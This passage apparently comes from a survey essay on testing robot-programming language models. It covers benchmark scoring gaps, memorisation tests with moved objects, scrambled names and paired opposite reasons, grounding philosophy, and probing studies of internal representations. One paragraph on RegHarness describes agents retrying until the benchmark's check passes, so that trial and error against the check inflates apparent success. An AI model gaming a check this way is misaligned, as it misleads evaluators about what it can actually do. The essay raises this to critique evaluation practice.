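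A check of the final state also misses what happened along the way. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested learned policies on tasks such as putting objects in a bin. One run counted as a success although the robot had dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an orange, the wrong object, inside it. The benchmark therefore records such events separately. It also gives partial credit for steps such as grasping an object. The best policy scored 0.43 with partial credit and succeeded in 28% of runs. Partial credit helps locate a weakness, but a robot would also earn some for lifting the mug and dropping it on the floor, which is a worse result for the parent than leaving the mug alone.

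Some scores mix success with other qualities. In one group of kitchen tasks in Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RLE-BENCH*, the score is

s × (0.80 + 0.20 × (1 − d/50,000)),

where s is the share of five trials that succeed and d is the number of practice steps. An agent that uses all its practice steps and succeeds every time scores 0.80. So does an agent that hardly practises and fails one trial in five. For a robot carrying hot tea, those are very different results.

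*CodeActionBench* uses one arrangement of objects per task, which makes comparisons fair but doesn't show whether an agent could cope if somebody moved the table. Ma and colleagues had coding agents train policies and compared scores during development with final scores. When the agents could practice on the tasks used in the final test, the two scores differed by less than 5 points. When the final test added disturbances that the agents hadn't seen, scores fell by 19 points in one simulator and 41 in another.

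Pausing the simulator while the model works hides how slow the model is. Astra's median attempt in *CodeActionBench* contained 33 seconds of robot motion but took almost eight minutes, and the simulated world stood still for most of that time. On the 54 Embodied First Exam tasks with both a paused and an unpaused version, Astra solved 23 with pausing and 17 without. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 15 to 5. Slowness may do no harm in many tidying tasks, where nothing moves by itself, but a toddler could reach a mug while the robot is still planning its grip.

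The harness can change the result as much as the model does. In the Standard Setting, Astra solved 34% of the core tests in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 22% in Claude Code, which would have put it behind Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon did better in Codex than in Google's harness, perhaps partly because Google's ends the session when a content filter blocks a reply. Runs that paired a model with another company's harness went through an adapter, so the comparisons aren't perfect.

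Nearly all these results come from simulation, and some simulators make holding objects easier than it is in reality. The exam's household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, for example, keep that benchmark's assisted grasping. Yang and colleagues report that results on their simulated benchmark correlate with results on real robots. This supports using simulation to compare policies, but a robot that succeeds 28% of the time in simulation may succeed at a different rate in a real kitchen.

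Wang and colleagues also had two agents guide a real metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. Over eight trials each, Astra always got further than Opus 5.5, which matches their ranking in simulation, and completed the whole wire in its last two trials. One game on one arm is not enough to show how well the exam predicts real performance.

### Scoring the reason

None of these five works scores whether the outcome served a reason the person gave. The instructions in *CodeActionBench* set goals, such as stacking three bowls, but give no reasons for them. In the Embodied First Exam, the instruction normally states each condition for success, with the thresholds the verifier uses. This is fair to the agent, but it means the agent doesn't have to infer a condition from a purpose. The exam's safety tasks come closest, because an agent can fail them by causing harm that the request didn't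 mention.

For the mug, a verifier could keep running the simulation after the robot stops. It could add a model of a toddler who can climb onto a chair, then test whether the toddler can touch the mug. Unlike a height check, this would detect when a chair beside the shelf puts the mug within reach. Someone would still have to decide how well the simulated toddler climbs and how long it keeps trying.

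The verifier would also have to report separately whether the robot achieved the goal and whether it satisfied the reason. A robot that threw the mug in the bin outside would keep it away from the toddler, so a score based on the reason alone would count that as a success.

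## Testing whether the program follows the goal or a remembered pattern

A verifier can show that the mug ended up out of the toddler's reach, but not why the program put it there. The model may have connected the reason to the heights of the shelves, or it may have copied a routine from its training text that happens to put cups on top shelves. In a single kitchen, both would lead to the same result. To tell them apart, a tester has to change one part of the task, keep the rest fixed, and check whether the program changes in the right way.

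### What each explanation predicts

| What changes | What stays fixed | If the program tracks the goal | If the model imitates a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | The goal and the kitchen | The mug goes to the same kind of place | Success falls when the wording is unusual |
| Function names | What the functions do, and their documentation | The program makes the same calls under the new names | The program uses the old names, or trusts a misleading one |
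| Object positions | The goal | The robot goes to the mug's new position | The robot reaches for the old position |
| Goal | The kitchen | The program brings about the new goal | The robot does the familiar task |
| Reason | The goal and the kitchen | The choice of shelf changes only if the new reason makes a different shelf suitable | The choice stays the same, or changes whenever certain words appear |

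A learned policy may remember movements, such as reaching 30 centimetres to the left, while a language model may remember a program template, such as finding an object, picking it up, finding a surface and putting the object down. The template still works when objects are moved, because the vision software supplies the new positions, and it works for many new goals if the model just swaps the nouns. Tests that move objects or name a different one can therefore reveal remembered movements, but they can easily fail to detect a remembered template.

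The main evidence on how wording affects robot planning is old. Wake and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and found that rephrasing the requests hardly changed the overall result but changed the results for some individual tasks.

### Moving the objects and changing the goal

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks for training and testing learned policies. Many policies score above 90% on it, which *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes largely to memorisation. That paper introduced a version with altered tasks. One alteration swaps the starting positions of two objects, such as a frying pan and a moka pot. Another, which researchers call a changed instruction, replaces "Put the moka pot on the stove" with "Put the frypan on the stove", which changes the goal as well as the wording.

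Fu and colleagues compared their coding agent, CaP-Agent0, with three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5) on 30 of these tasks.

| Group of tasks | What changed | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | CaP-Agent0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Positions | 0% | 0% | 17% | 22% |
| Goal | Positions | 0% | 0% | 38% | 26% |
| Spatial | Positions | 0% | 0% | 20% | 12% |
| Object | Instruction | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% |
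| Goal | Instruction | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Spatial | Instruction | 0% | 0% | 1% | 14% |

When objects moved, CaP-Agent0 did slightly better than π0.5 on one group and worse on the other two, averaging 20% to π0.5's 25%. When the instruction changed, CaP-Agent0 averaged 16% and π0.5 averaged less than 1%.

π0.5 scores 97% on the original LIBERO, according to *CaPtain* (2026), so the changes removed almost all of its success. A breakdown by Elmaaroufi and colleagues makes memorisation look even more likely. In the object group with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded in all 50 trials with the barbecue sauce and about half of those with the butter, but in almost none with most other objects. Those two objects account for roughly 15 of its 17 percentage points. The two code-writing agents in the same breakdown had partial success across many objects.

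The comparison is good evidence that π0.5 had learned particular tasks, but much weaker evidence that CaP-Agent0 understood the new ones. π0.5 had trained on the original instructions, so the changed ones were outside its training. CaP-Agent0 had no LIBERO training, so the original and changed tasks were about equally new to it. Its separate vision model looks for whatever object the program names, so a pick-and-place template with "frypan" in place of "moka pot" could pass this test. Comparing CaP-Agent0's own scores before and after the change would be more useful, but the table covers only changed tasks.

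### How much success survives a new layout

The *RoboDojo* benchmark (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows that kind of comparison. It has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, 12 of which test whether a policy can cope with new backgrounds, lighting, target objects and up to 25 pieces of clutter. A non-profit foundation runs the public leaderboard.

One way to measure the effect of a new layout is the share of success that survives it:

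retention = success with randomised layouts / success with the usual layouts.

*Make Code as Policy Great Again* uses the leaderboard's results to report a median retention of 12% to 16% for learned policies and 87% for GPT-6 Astra, which acted through a set of tools. Retention compares each system with itself, so being stronger overall doesn't by itself raise a system's retention.

It also leaves out how well the system performed originally. On five RoboDojo tasks in the same paper, the best learned policy succeeded in 58.1% of attempts and Astra with the tools in 34.4%. If the retention rates above held for these tasks, the learned policy's success rate would fall to about 8% and Astra's to about 30%. The learned policy might still be the better choice for a factory where objects stay in the same positions.

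Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on another benchmark in *Robo-Harness K1*. They gave Gemini 3.7 Flash tools for measuring a scene and tested it on ten tasks for a two-armed robot. When lighting, textures, clutter and table height varied, its success rate fell from 32% to 28%, so it kept 88% of its original score. Two trained policies, RDT and π0, kept only 37% and 36% of their published scores under the same kind of change, though both scored much higher than Gemini without these variations.

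These results are strong evidence that Astra and Gemini do not rely on remembered positions. They are weaker evidence about models that write the whole program first, because Astra and Gemini chose tools during the task. The tools also helped them adapt, since a depth measurement is as accurate in a new layout as in an old one.

### Failures of perception and successes of the interface

The kitchen robot might put the mug on the wrong shelf because the model ignored the toddler, or because it misjudged the shelf's height. Li and colleagues describe a clear case of the second kind of error. Gemini correctly named the bowl to pick up and the plate to put it on. It then swept the gripper back and forth over 14 centimetres in six consecutive moves without centring it above the bowl.

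The researchers ran the same 60 LIBERO-PRO tasks with and without the measuring tools:

| Model | Camera images only | With measuring tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16.7% | 71.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.3% | 93.3% |

The tools didn't explain the goals to the models, so misunderstanding the goals can't have caused most of Gemini's failures without the tools. On the spatial tasks alone, the tools raised its success rate from 5% to 75%.

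In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) looked at single movements instead of whole tasks. Astra controlled robots directly in 12 benchmarks and wrote a short statement of each movement's purpose. A second copy of Astra then judged whether the movement had achieved that purpose. Only 0.2% of the failed movements involved the wrong object, category or order. Most of the other failures were physical, such as a poor grip.

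That figure can't show whether Astra understood the goals, because the critic compared each movement with Astra's own statement. If Astra wrote "put the mug on the bottom shelf" and did so, the movement would count as a success even though the toddler could reach the mug. But the result suggests that a failed task is usually poor evidence of a misunderstood goal.

The interface can also inflate a model's success rate. *RegHarness* (2026) describes running LIBERO-PRO so that the agent keeps trying until the benchmark's check passes or its budget runs out. An agent with an independent 20% chance of passing on each try would pass within ten tries 89% of the time. In the mug example, a model that ignored the toddler could put the mug on the bottom shelf, receive a failed result, and then move the mug to the top shelf.

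The coding agent in *CaAP* (2026) had no access to the check and had to decide when it had finished. It succeeded in 49.6% of LIBERO-PRO attempts. The goal was true at some point in 53.9% of attempts, so in a few cases the agent reached the goal and then undid it. Its success with changed instructions ranged from 17.2% in the goal group to 62.2% in the spatial group. The goal group includes harder physical work, such as moving hinged or sliding parts, so its low score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent misread the goal.

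CaP-Agent0's scores are now well out of date. In October 2026, Chu and colleagues reported 91.8% on the same six LIBERO-PRO conditions for their coding agent, which had no task-specific functions, earlier practice or access to the check. Low ability is therefore no longer a reason for caution about such agents. But *CaPtain* reports 78.5% for a model with only four billion parameters, trained in simulation. If a model that small can pass most of the altered tasks, passing them probably doesn't require much insight into what people want.

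### Tasks that no model had seen

Another approach is to invent a task, so that the training data can't contain a solution. Berman and colleagues did this with TwinFlipper, the pinball-like game in their robotics study. The player controls a set of flippers under a ball. The score is the total time the ball spends above a certain height without touching anything, before it drops past the flippers.

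Controlled bouncing earns more than the obvious strategy of hitting the ball as hard as possible. Suppose a hard hit earns one second but loses the ball, while a gentle bounce earns 0.3 seconds and keeps it in play. Twenty gentle bounces would then earn six seconds. A model that applies the scoring rule may therefore look for the gentler strategy.

Berman and colleagues also kept two standard tasks, balancing a pendulum and controlling a hopping robot, because their solutions are common in training data. All the models played TwinFlipper badly when they chose each movement themselves, but the newer ones improved with practice when they wrote Python controllers. No model could have remembered a finished solution, so they must have improved by using the results of earlier attempts. They didn't necessarily start from nothing, because they could adapt code for ordinary pinball, paddle games or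 the physics of bouncing balls, which are all in the training data.

In the map course, models planned a robot dog's whole route without a camera. Few completed even the short route without practice. Practice helped on that route, but twenty practice runs on a longer one produced no successes. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models were learning a specific sequence of commands and aren't yet general planners.

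That is a reasonable reading, though small errors could produce the same result. A robot that turns three degrees too far is 52 centimetres off course after ten metres, and it can't correct this without a camera, so a model could understand the long map perfectly and still send the robot into a wall. It would help to let a model practise in one short corridor and then test it in another of the same length with different turns. The practice should still help if the model has learned how the robot responds to commands, but it should be nearly useless if the model has learned a sequence.

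Those models are also older than GPT-6 Astra, which has since done very well in unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The standard harness's score alone would have greatly understated what Astra could work out. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person. It wrote down the rules of each game in a shorthand it made up as it played, which is hard to explain as recall of a known solution. The games don't involve gripping anything, so they can't show how well Astra would cope with a new physical task.

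A new task may also be closer to old ones than its designers think, and success on it means little unless we know how new it is. *LIBERO-PRO* changes the goal but keeps the objects and scenes of LIBERO, a benchmark that has been public since 2023. *SEAR* (2026) varies the distance between practice and test tasks. Claude Opus 5 writes robot programs while practising on one family of benchmarks, and the programs are then graded on another. After practice on LIBERO, its programs succeeded in about 66% of attempts on an altered version of LIBERO. When frozen programs were tested on a different family and received the new instructions only at run time, average success ranged from 15% to 29%. The two conditions differ in other ways too, so distance may not explain the whole gap.

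### Changing the names

Function names such as `pick_up` tell a model a lot about how to use them. Planning researchers have long tested how much models depend on such names by replacing them with nonsense. Take the earlier PDDL action for putting an item on a surface. With its names scrambled, it might look like this:

```
(:action q7x
  :parameters (?a ?b)
  :precondition (m4k ?a)
  :effect (and (z9p ?a ?b) (t2w) (not (m4k ?a))))
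```

The scrambled version keeps the same logic. If `m4k` is true of an item, `q7x` makes `m4k` false and makes `z9p` true of the item and a surface. A classical planner therefore solves both versions equally well, but a model that relies on associations with words like "holding" should do worse on the scrambled one.

The best-known example is Mystery Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle with its names scrambled. Some early language models couldn't solve any of the scrambled problems. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, on 40 block-stacking problems, replacing the names in stages. The model solved 67.5% of the problems with the ordinary names and 40.0% with every name replaced. It never refused to answer, but it wrote more actions that were malformed or impossible at that point in the plan.

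Newer models depend on names much less. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including stacking problems with up to 477 blocks, and used software to check every plan.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
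| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

On the block-stacking problems alone, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 19 to 3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 34 to 31.

A model might pass this test by recognising the original puzzle despite the scrambling. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often did so in four domains, including block stacking, and never in the other four. But recognition can't be the main explanation for its success, because scrambling reduced its score about equally in both groups. It solved seven fewer problems in each group, keeping 93% of its success in the domains it recognised and 95% in the others. It did need far more reasoning for the scrambled problems.

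*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning on scrambled problems grew in proportion to the number of steps a solution required. We would expect this from a model that works through the steps, but not from one that recalls an answer.

Training a model on scrambled names can make this test less informative. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026), researchers trained a model on planning problems in which they gradually replaced the names with arbitrary symbols. A model trained this way may do well on scrambled names without understanding what a person wants any better.

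The choice of replacement names also matters. *Lomekwi* (2026) describes a puzzle environment whose objects have pronounceable nonsense names such as "mifkand". Claude Opus invented a fantasy game around the words, including a hint the environment never gave. It still solved 24 of 40 episodes, but its reasoning was mostly about things that didn't exist. Random strings of letters and numbers are less likely to suggest a story.

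Misleading names are a harder test than meaningless ones. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) separates the two because a meaningful but wrong name can lead a reader to a confident mistake. *When Names Disappear* (2025) gives the example of a function named `compute_max` that adds numbers. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 noticed a reversed pair of physics terms in readable code by following the plus and minus signs. When researchers made a program hard to read and then asked the model to restore it, the model kept all the wrong names. It could check a name against what the code did, but didn't always do so when this took more work.

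None of these experiments involves a robot. The closest parallel is *Live API-Bench* (2025), which tests software agents whose tools have names like `FUNC_0` and inputs like `ARG_1`. A published test that does the same with a robot's functions is hard to find, although one would be easy to build. The mug program could run with two names swapped and correct documentation:

```
open_gripper()     # closes the fingers
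close_gripper()    # opens the fingers
```

If the two gripper functions swap names, a model that follows the documentation calls `open_gripper()` to grasp the mug, while one that follows habit calls `close_gripper()` and leaves the mug on the table. One mistake wouldn't prove much, since an experienced engineer might make it too. A more informative test would be whether the model corrects the program after the fingers move the wrong way. The documentation has to be complete, because otherwise the new names remove information that any programmer would need.

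### Opposite reasons for the same goal

Renaming tests whether a model can work without familiar words, but it doesn't test whether the program serves the person's purpose. For that, the goal should stay the same while the reason reverses. Suppose a simulated kitchen has shelves at 20, 40, 110 and 150 centimetres, and a toddler who can reach 90. The instruction is always "Put the mug on a shelf", with one of four endings:

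| Ending | Shelves that pass |
|---|---|
| "so the toddler cannot reach it" | 110 and 150 cm |
| "so the toddler can reach it" | 20 and 40 cm |
| "so the table is clear" | All four |
| No reason | All four |

One verifier checks that the mug is on a shelf. A second checks whether the simulated toddler can touch the mug, and the required answer depends on the ending. The third ending is a control. It gives a real reason unrelated to height, so it shouldn't change how often the robot uses the high shelves.

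The opposite reasons are important because text about toddlers and cups is mostly safety advice. A model that has learned to associate "toddler" with "high shelf" would pass the first condition every time and fail the second. These are the main patterns to look for:

| "Cannot reach" | "Can reach" | "Table is clear" | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High shelf | Low shelf | Same as with no reason | The program follows the reason |
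| High shelf | High shelf | Same as with no reason | The word "toddler" triggers a remembered safety pattern |
| First shelf in the list | First shelf in the list | First shelf in the list | A template that ignores the reason |
| Choice changes | Choice changes in the same way | Choice changes in the same way | Any extra text affects the program |

Evaluators should score trials in pairs that use the same kitchen but give opposite reasons, and count a pair as passed only if the model passes both trials. A model that always chooses a high shelf passes half of the trials but none of the pairs. A model that chooses at random also passes half of the trials on average, but only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the pairs. With 20 pairs, each in a different kitchen, it would pass ten or more only about 1.4% of the time.

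Some precautions would rule out other explanations. The program should have access to exact shelf heights and a reliable placing function, so that a bad measurement or a dropped mug doesn't look like a misunderstanding. The model should get one attempt and no access to either verifier. The order of the shelves in the list and the robot's distance from the shelves should vary. The mug should be empty and plastic, because a model might sensibly refuse to put hot tea or china within a toddler's reach.

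Nobody appears to have published a paired-reason test. The Embodied Safety Exam comes close by pairing hazardous requests with harmless ones, but it changes the request itself rather than only the reason for it. A paired-reason test needs only a simulator and a few short prompts, so it is probably missing because most robotics researchers have been trying to measure whether the robot can do the task at all.

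A model could still get a perfect score by following one simple pattern, in which "cannot reach" means a high shelf and "can reach" means a low one. Harder reasons can make this pattern fail. If the mug is for a brother who uses a wheelchair and can't bend down, the lowest and highest shelves are both wrong. The pattern would also fail if there were a chair beside the 110-centimetre shelf. A model could in principle have a remembered pattern for each of these cases too, but that becomes a weaker explanation as the model handles more varied cases.

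Unlike direct control, code as policy also lets researchers save the model's program and test it in other kitchens without calling the model again. Suppose two programs both put the mug at 150 centimetres in the first kitchen. One compares each shelf's height with the toddler's reach, and the other selects `shelves[3]`, the fourth shelf in the list. In a kitchen where the fourth shelf is the lowest, only the first program keeps the mug away from the toddler.

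## What grounding requires, and what is found inside the models

Even if a model passed the paired-reason test in twenty different kitchens, writing programs that followed the parent's reason, it would still be unclear whether "mug" means anything to the model or only to the people who read the code. Philosophers and linguists disagree about this because they disagree about what connects a word to a thing. Other researchers have looked inside models to find out what information the models represent as they run.

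### Harnad's dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Every definition consists of more characters, so a person who knows none of them can never connect them to objects such as a mug or a shelf. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He wanted symbols to have meaning for the system that uses them. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) uses a book as a contrasting example, since its symbols have meaning for readers but not for the book itself.

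In Harnad's solution, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes it, a system first forms "iconic" representations, which resemble what reaches its sensors. It then reduces them to "categorical" ones, which keep only the features that distinguish, for example, mugs from bowls. These ground a basic set of names, which the system can combine into other expressions.

A robot that runs model-written code looks a lot like this. As Cohen and colleagues point out, ready-made detectors and controllers ground the symbols, and the program combines them. On Harnad's account, then, there is a good case that the whole system is grounded.

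The language model has a weaker claim to grounding. If somebody installs a faulty detector that labels bowls as mugs, the robot will fetch bowls, although the language model hasn't changed. The saved program would also keep fetching mugs if somebody deleted the model. A model that receives camera images has a stronger claim, because it could recognize the bowl in the gripper and rewrite the program. To do that, it needs its own connection between the word "mug" and what mugs look like.

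### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intents that people use them to convey:

M ⊆ E × I.

Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. The intent behind the parent's request about the mug includes keeping it away from the toddler. A stated reason puts part of the intent into words, but the listener still has to connect those words to what is in the kitchen.

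Their best-known example is an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded English speakers. It learns to predict their messages well enough to cut the cable and impersonate one of them in small talk. But when the other person describes a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one, because it has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with an object. It also can't give her useful advice when she asks for help against a bear.

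Bender and Koller's second example is a model trained on all the valid Java programs on GitHub, but without any inputs, outputs or compiler. They argue that it couldn't work out a program's output, because the text of a program doesn't show what the program does when it runs. They concede that unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, could supply some of the missing information to a learner built to interpret them.

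*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this by training language models on two groups of programs, one with source code and example inputs and outputs, the other with source code alone. The models could then work out some of the outputs for programs in the second group, including made-up ciphers. This suggests that a few examples of what code does can give meaning to a lot of code that comes without examples. It isn't a clean refutation, though, because the models had seen what other programs do.

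Bender and Koller limit their argument to models trained purely on form, so it doesn't apply directly to today's coding agents, because developers also train models on images, people's ratings and whether code works. The argument is still a useful warning about fluent output. The octopus's messages made sense to their reader because she assumed somebody meant something by them, and a parent reading a tidy robot program may assume the same.

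### Meaning as relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that meaning depends on reference, the link to objects. "Justice" has meaning but no object to point at. A postage stamp could be made of glass or exist only as a database entry, because its role makes it a stamp. Someone pays for it so that a letter will be delivered. On this view, a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts, and reference is one optional part. Bender and Koller's octopus may therefore know a good deal about coconuts without knowing what one looks like.

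This account fits the reason in the parent's request better than it fits the mug. Whether something is "out of reach" depends on how a person's height and arm length compare with the height of a surface, and perhaps on whether there is a chair the person could climb on, so no detector finds it in an image. A model can learn these relations from text, and the function `out_of_reach` encodes some of them. The model therefore contributes some meaning of its own, even if a separate detector finds the mug.

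A robot can't learn which way "left" is from the relations between words alone, but a few examples may be enough to establish it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 some directions in a grid of text characters. GPT-3 could then apply related directions in new grids, even rotated ones. The worked examples in a Code as Policies prompt serve a similar purpose when they show that moving left means a negative number.

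Another reply is that models inherit reference from people. We can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it, because we belong to a community that uses the name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that language models may inherit reference in much the same way. That could explain how "mug" refers to mugs in general. But the parent means one particular mug on one particular table, and no amount of text from other people can identify it, so the robot needs a camera.

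### When a vector refers to something

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how vectors, the lists of numbers inside a language model, could refer to things. They set aside four other uses of "grounding", such as linking words to sensory data or to a database. Each of these connects one representation to another, but doesn't explain how any representation connects to the world.

One proposal, based on philosophical theories of mental content, sets two main requirements for grounding. The representation must be causally connected to the thing in a way that carries information about it, and learning or selection must have given the representation the function of tracking that thing. The second requirement makes error possible. A detector whose function is to find mugs is wrong when it marks a bowl, but smoke without fire isn't an error because smoke doesn't have the function of indicating fire.

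They argue that some text-only models can meet both requirements. People who handle mugs write about them, so the text carries indirect information about mugs. Developers then train the model on human ratings that reward true statements, which gives it the function of getting facts right. This second step is doubtful because the raters also judge text, often from what they have read.

Having a robot body doesn't automatically ground a language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot in SayCan, Google's 2022 planner, did nothing to ground its language model, because the model never learned from whether the robot succeeded. They have similar doubts about CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. If a robot's detector were trained only in that way, their account might imply that neither the detector nor the language model refers to a mug, even when the robot is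 picking it up. That is hard to accept if the robot reliably fetches mugs. One way to avoid this implication is to treat the engineers' choice of a working detector as a kind of selection.

The small Qwen model that Fu and colleagues trained is more plausibly grounded than SayCan's model, because the state of the simulated world determined its rewards. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this kind of grounding for an agent that learned the names of objects in a virtual room.

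### Whether feedback grounds the model

A coding agent can also learn from the outcome during a task. For example, it might see from a printed shelf height that its program uses the wrong unit.

For Harnad, a printed measurement is still only a symbol, so a camera image would contribute more to grounding. Bender and Koller accept that data about whether communication succeeded could help a system learn meaning. For Piantadosi and Hill, the measurement adds to a web of relations that already had meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can temporarily acquire a function that depends on the world when its prompt contains suitable examples. They don't discuss robots that revise their own code, but the same reasoning seems to apply. The effect would end with the conversation, whereas training of the kind Qwen received changes the model itself.

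On most of these accounts, feedback therefore strengthens the case that the model's words are grounded. But a model could refer to the mug, the shelf and the toddler and still choose the bottom shelf. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that grounding isn't enough for understanding. For the parent, the more important questions are which facts the model represents and whether those facts shape the program. It might represent the state of the world (the mug is on the table), the goal (the mug should be on the shelf) or the reason (the toddler shouldn't get it), and evidence that it represents one of these isn't evidence that it represents the others.

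### The state of the world: a robot on a grid

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from these activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that fact.

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used probes on a model that writes robot programs. The robot, Karel, comes from a teaching language and moves on an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers. It has five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. The programs have no loops or conditions.

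The experiment went as follows:

1. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions. They ran each one on five grids and recorded the grids before and after.
2. They trained a model with 350 million parameters, starting from scratch, to predict the next token in this data. The text showed the five pairs of grids and then the program, but never where the robot was partway through.
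3. They gave the model 10,000 new sets of grids and had it write a program for each. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs were correct on all five pairs.
4. While the model wrote, they saved its activations after each instruction. They also ran the unfinished program to find out where the robot would be at that point.
5. They trained probes to predict three facts from the activations: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle.

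The probes' combined accuracy (the geometric mean of the three accuracies) ranged from 63.2% for the simplest probe to 82.3% for the most powerful. During the second half of training, it rose along with the share of correct programs. This fits the idea that tracking the robot helps the model write programs, although any two measures that improve during training will tend to rise together, even if neither affects the other.

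The model could not have just recalled positions from complete programs it had seen, because the test also included programs shorter than any in the training data. Jin and Rinard also looked for signs that the model plans ahead. The best probe predicted the robot's state two instructions later with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the state would not change. For one instruction ahead, the probe was less accurate than that assumption, at 79.2% compared with 83.9%. The comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage because the assumption starts from the exact current state, but the results are still weak evidence of planning.

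### Was the probe doing the work?

These results could also arise if the activations contained only a list of the instructions so far and the probe had learned to work out the robot's state from that list. In that case the probe, rather than the model, would be tracking the robot.

Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the instructions mean. A robot that faces north and runs "turn right, move" normally ends up one square to the east, but it ends up one square to the west if "left" and "right" swap meanings. The researchers kept the model's original activations, worked out where the robot would go under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict the resulting positions. If the activations held only a list of instructions, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

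They also tried a more thorough scramble, in which "turn right" means "move", "move" means "turn left", and so on. These are the accuracies for the robot's current state:

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five meanings scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

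Accuracy fell in every case, so a bare list of instructions can't fully explain the results. The drop from swapping left and right was small, at 1.7 percentage points for the most powerful probe. Jin and Rinard expect a small drop because the swapped path mirrors the original, and a probe can easily convert between them. The full scramble is the better test, and it lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points.

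Even so, the most powerful probe reached 76.1% with scrambled meanings. It can evidently learn a lot on its own, so its 82.3% overstates how clearly the model represents the robot's state. The gap between the columns is better evidence than any single accuracy.

### From information to use

A model can also contain information that it never uses. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard says that whether the model uses its internal picture to solve the puzzles is an open question, which the experiments weren't designed to answer. Jin adds that the programming language was very simple and the model relatively small.

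To show that a model uses the information it encodes, researchers have to change that information and check whether the output changes to match. Two teams did this with Othello-GPT, a model trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), they edited the model's activations to change a disc from black to white or to erase it. The model then produced moves that were legal only on the edited board, so it was using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

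The same test would work for Karel. Researchers could edit the activations so that the robot appears one square further east, then check whether the rest of the program moves it one square less to the east. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) stresses that such an edit should leave unrelated information intact, and compares its edits with random ones and with edits aimed at the wrong target. Without these comparisons, a changed program might only mean that the edit had damaged the model.

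There is good evidence that small models can represent the state of a simple world, and causal evidence that one of the two models uses that representation. Neither model had to track a real kitchen through a camera.

### The goal: a square on a map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's open general-purpose model GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid by choosing one step at a time. The prompt showed the whole grid as text.

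Probes recovered a coarse map from the model's activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several steps long. The activations held more of the overall layout and longer plans before the model wrote out its reasoning, and mostly the next step afterwards. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the maps, which suggests that it used them but doesn't prove it.

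A model may represent where the goal square is without representing it as the place to reach. The prompt gave the square's position, so it isn't surprising that a probe could find it. The model's behaviour is better evidence of whether it was pursuing the goal. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17% of trials. But when the model made a wrong move in the grids without a door, the move was towards the key 75% of the time. The model may have learned to go for keys from its training text, because keys in games are usually worth collecting.

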